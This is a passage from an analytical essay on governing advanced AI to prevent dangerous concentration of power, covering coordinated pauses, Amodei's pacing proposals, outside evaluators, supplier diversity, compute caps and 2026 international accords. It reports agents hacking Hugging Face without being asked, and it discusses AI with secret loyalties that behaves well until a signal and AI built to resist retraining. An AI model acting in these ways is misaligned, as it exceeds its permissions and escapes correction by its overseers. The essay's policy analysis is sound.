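With these invented numbers, changing the size of the lead mostly lowers one risk while raising the other. Only the slowdown that everyone joins reduces both.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four ways for developers to pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree beforehand to pause, submit their models to one auditor and all pause if any model fails, or be required by law to run tests and pause. A major obstacle is competition law, which exists largely to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

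One company could also pause alone to see whether others followed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies to Alexander that the company could move its researchers to alignment and product work, then resume training if nobody joined it. He doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. A company that paused alone in this way would lose some of its lead, but much less than if it stopped for good.

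### Amodei's plan to slow down

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a statement that the world "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

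He proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time for alignment.

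*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would, among other things, limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that outcome by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

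But a fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. If a new generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16 per cent. If AI cuts the cycle to 14 days, the wait doubles it, and if the cycle falls to two days, the wait makes it eight times as long. So the rule would matter most in the kind of takeoff that could turn a short lead into a decisive one. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. It might also avoid the rule by releasing many improvements, each too small to count as a new frontier model.

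Critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. In late September, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that developers had agreed to pace themselves and then released models that beat their previous best results. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation and that his proposals all benefit his company. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races in order to show others good practice, and that this encourages them to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

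Along with the 14-day wait, Anthropic announced that it is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The delay is a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors, though it is shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose after each major advance.

Some people go further than Karpf and say the warnings themselves are a business ploy. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies with a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread, but it does not address Karpf's objection to letting a company design the remedy.

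Amodei's plan would also do little to stop a country from dominating. He wants to slow AI development without giving up America's lead over China, and he supports stricter controls on chip exports. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI. If the plan worked perfectly, American companies would stay closer together, but the United States might pull further ahead of other countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that dangers on the scale Amodei describes require a certifying body with legitimacy beyond any one alliance.

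### AI that puts the law before its owner

The leaders of an organisation that is far ahead in AI may still find it hard to seize power if their AI refuses to help. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training the models to do otherwise.

An AI constrained only by the law could still help destroy a democracy, because legislatures can give their power away. On 23 March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, so the vote was hardly free, but judges and officials treated the result as law. An AI civil service would need some way to recognise that it should not treat such a result as law.

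*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave, is meant to provide one. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic gives the order. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, includes a commitment against using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

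To follow these rules, the AI has to take sides in the disputes where citizens disagree most about who is right. The rules also don't fully cover every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its generally available models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a model for the armed forces could be one of these.

Whoever trains an AI can also train the rule out of it. Developers could try to make the AI resist retraining, but then nobody could correct its mistakes, and an AI with a slightly wrong idea of legitimacy might block a lawful government. A compromise would be to let people change the AI only if several independent bodies, such as the company's board, a regulator and an outside assessor, agreed. This would make both secret retraining and hasty corrections harder.

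### Outside assessors

Rules for an AI's behaviour are of little use if it has a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for such loyalties. Testing finished models may not be enough, because a disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it received a signal. Auditors could learn more by checking who chose the training data, who approved each change and whether anyone bypassed the records. Amodei proposes that evaluators examine training processes as well as finished models. His main concern is alignment, but the proposal also matters for preventing coups.

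In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

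Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks assessors without that support would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. The assessors would work next to people who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were assessing. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

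METR's published reviews count somewhat against this prediction, since they criticised Anthropic's evidence. But an assessor who finds a secret loyalty must be able to act on it. A chief executive planning a coup would probably end the assessors' access before they found anything, and their sudden departure might be the only warning to outsiders. A law would make the assessors harder to remove. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports requiring every leading developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and to publish regular risk reports. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027.

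Outsiders also need to know what an AI model must do to pass an evaluation. In August the White House refused to publish a framework for evaluating AI models, which it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Secrecy may keep dangerous details from criminals, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests would detect an AI built to serve one person.

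### Several suppliers for one government

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling AI with a secret loyalty. If an army buys from one company, the chance that all its AI is disloyal is 5 per cent. If it buys from three, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's AI is disloyal rises to 14 per cent. The policy therefore helps only if two loyal systems can contain a disloyal one. An army could arrange this by making sure no single supplier's AI controlled all its communications, or all the forces near the capital.

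Having several AI suppliers offers much less protection against a head of government, who can demand obedience from all of them. It may even make obedience easier to obtain, because a government with five suppliers needs only one that will remove the safeguards. When Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions in early 2026, the Pentagon turned to its competitors. The rule about obeying the law therefore has to apply to every supplier.

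### Joint projects and shared benefits

States could build advanced AI together to keep any one of them from getting ahead. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill have suggested Intelsat as a model. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in communications satellites, yet it joined other countries in an organisation to own and run a global system. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the shares. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 prevented any member from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes, so the United States gave up formal control of the system.

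A joint AI project, unlike Intelsat, might produce something that could be used to conquer its members. The country that hosted the data centres could seize them, or the project's managers could try to keep the AI for themselves. A single project would also remove the competitors who might have stopped either of them. Members could reduce these dangers by keeping copies of the AI, and enough chips to run it, on their own territory, but spies would then have more places to steal it from.

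States could also keep their projects separate and agree to share the gains. The best time for such a deal is before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning everything, and each values a fraction x of the world's resources at √x, so each additional share adds less value than the last. Competing is worth 0.5 to each state, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. If one state's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, competing is worth 0.95 to it, so it will accept no less than about 90 per cent of the resources (0.95²). Its rival would gain from any share above 0.25 per cent (0.05²), so the two could still reach a deal, but a far less equal one.

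In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that people who think racing is in a powerful state's interest underestimate its risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. If this is right, states have a selfish reason to cooperate. But a promise to share gives little protection once the winner can safely break it, so the losing side would need to keep some leverage, such as its own chips or the means to shut down the winner's.

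### Banning superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, would avoid the problem by not building the most dangerous AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI becomes especially hard to control when it combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can get most of the benefits from tools that lack at least one of these. He proposes that governments track large concentrations of computing power and cap the computation used at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The training limit is nearly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

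Better software weakens any fixed cap on the computing power used to train a model. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after three years a model trained at the cap will be as good as one that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had built their business around it.

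Barnett and Scher's 2025 paper on governance to avoid extinction recommends that states first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, monitor how they are used and be able to shut them down. They would then have the option of halting development even if they had not yet agreed that they should. Large data centres are easy to find, which would help both inspectors and saboteurs.

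A ban works only if other states can find and stop a secret project before it gains a decisive lead. Suppose the project needs 12 months to gain that lead, inspectors need six to find it, and governments need three more to agree on a response and carry it out. That leaves three months to spare. If better software shortened the project to six months, inspectors would find it only as it succeeded, leaving governments no time to respond. A ban that allowed unrestricted software research would therefore become less reliable as software improved. Restricting that research would require governments to monitor individual scientists and the AI systems that now do part of their work.

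Amodei argues that halting the development of powerful AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This is a good objection to a ban that only democracies would obey, but Aguirre, like Barnett and Scher, wants a ban that also binds China. They disagree with Amodei mostly about whether China would accept such a ban and whether anyone could check compliance.

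### What governments and companies promised in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that developers should set up: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The risks it mentions include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, but not seizures of power.

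The accord creates no new legal requirements and only vaguely mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning their own standards body since July, which would decide, among other things, how companies should report incidents.

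A board committee may be a weak check on a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that relies on the chief executive's AI for its information could be weaker still.

The Paris Call of 9 November brought in other governments. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain among the signatories, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised to have ways to shut down their AI, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The declaration provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious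 incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The French presidency published the text as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is not a treaty that a court could enforce. In a sentence relevant to singletons, the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

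On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding, because only the Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

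The two leading powers have agreed on much less than any of this. Amodei mentions that during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but it would not limit what either side builds.

### Expiry dates, amendments and delay

If someone did come to dominate the world, the remaining hope would be to stop their values from becoming permanent. Expiry dates could help, because the rulers' laws would lapse unless enough people wanted to renew them. Suppose a world charter needs a majority vote every 20 years and has a 90 per cent chance of passing each time. It would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten votes, or 200 years. But if its rulers could shape public opinion well enough to raise the chance of passing each vote to 99.9 per cent, the charter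 would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Rulers have often escaped time limits on their power. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office on time. In 82 BC, Sulla marched his army into Rome and became dictator without a time limit, although he later resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The limit had worked while other Romans had enough soldiers and influence to enforce it.

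Amendment rules allow mistakes to be corrected, but rulers can also use them to remove limits on their own power. In March 2018, China's parliament abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. Limits on a leader's power should therefore be much harder to change than other rules, and the people who vote on changing them should not depend on that leader for their careers.

Delay is useful for irreversible decisions, such as handing over distant galaxies or giving an AI permanent authority. A constitution could require two votes 30 years apart. If each generation had an independent 20 per cent chance of approving a disastrous decision, two votes would cut the risk to 4 per cent. The wait would also delay good decisions, and the protection would largely disappear if the same AI advised both generations.

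States have managed this kind of delay before. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze seven countries' territorial claims without settling them, and none has since tried to take its claim by force. But Antarctica was expensive to reach and had little that anyone could profitably extract. A state that could quickly claim most of the solar system's energy would have a far stronger reason to break such an agreement.

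### Who could enforce the rules

No outside agreement could restrain a singleton, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it for breaking one, so the limits would have to be built into how it worked. For example, its most powerful AI might run only if at least seven of nine key-holders renewed its licence each year. If a ruler had an independent 50 per cent chance of controlling each key-holder, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that the ruler controlled enough of them to renew the licence alone. If the chance for each were 80 per cent, that figure would rise to 74 per cent. The arrangement also fails if the ruler can build another AI that needs no licence. It could therefore work only if people set it up before the takeover and the AI refused to help anyone get around it.

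A global body set up to prevent a singleton could become one itself. If it were strong enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence, it might also be strong enough to stop anyone from challenging it, which is part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The definition also requires control over major matters such as taxes and territory, which a body that could only inspect and shut down data centres would lack. But its powers could expand, especially if it used very advanced AI to look for illegal AI.

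States could enforce the rules on one another instead of creating a single agency above them all. If three blocs have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's military power, any two can restrain the third. This stops working if one bloc gains more than half of that power, or if two of them decide to rule together.

They could also keep the enforcer weak, with human inspectors, a budget that its members renew each year, and no forces of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works roughly like this. It has never threatened to become a singleton, but it also could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The rest of the world has been able to live with one more small nuclear power, but it might not be able to live with a state that broke a ban on superintelligence.
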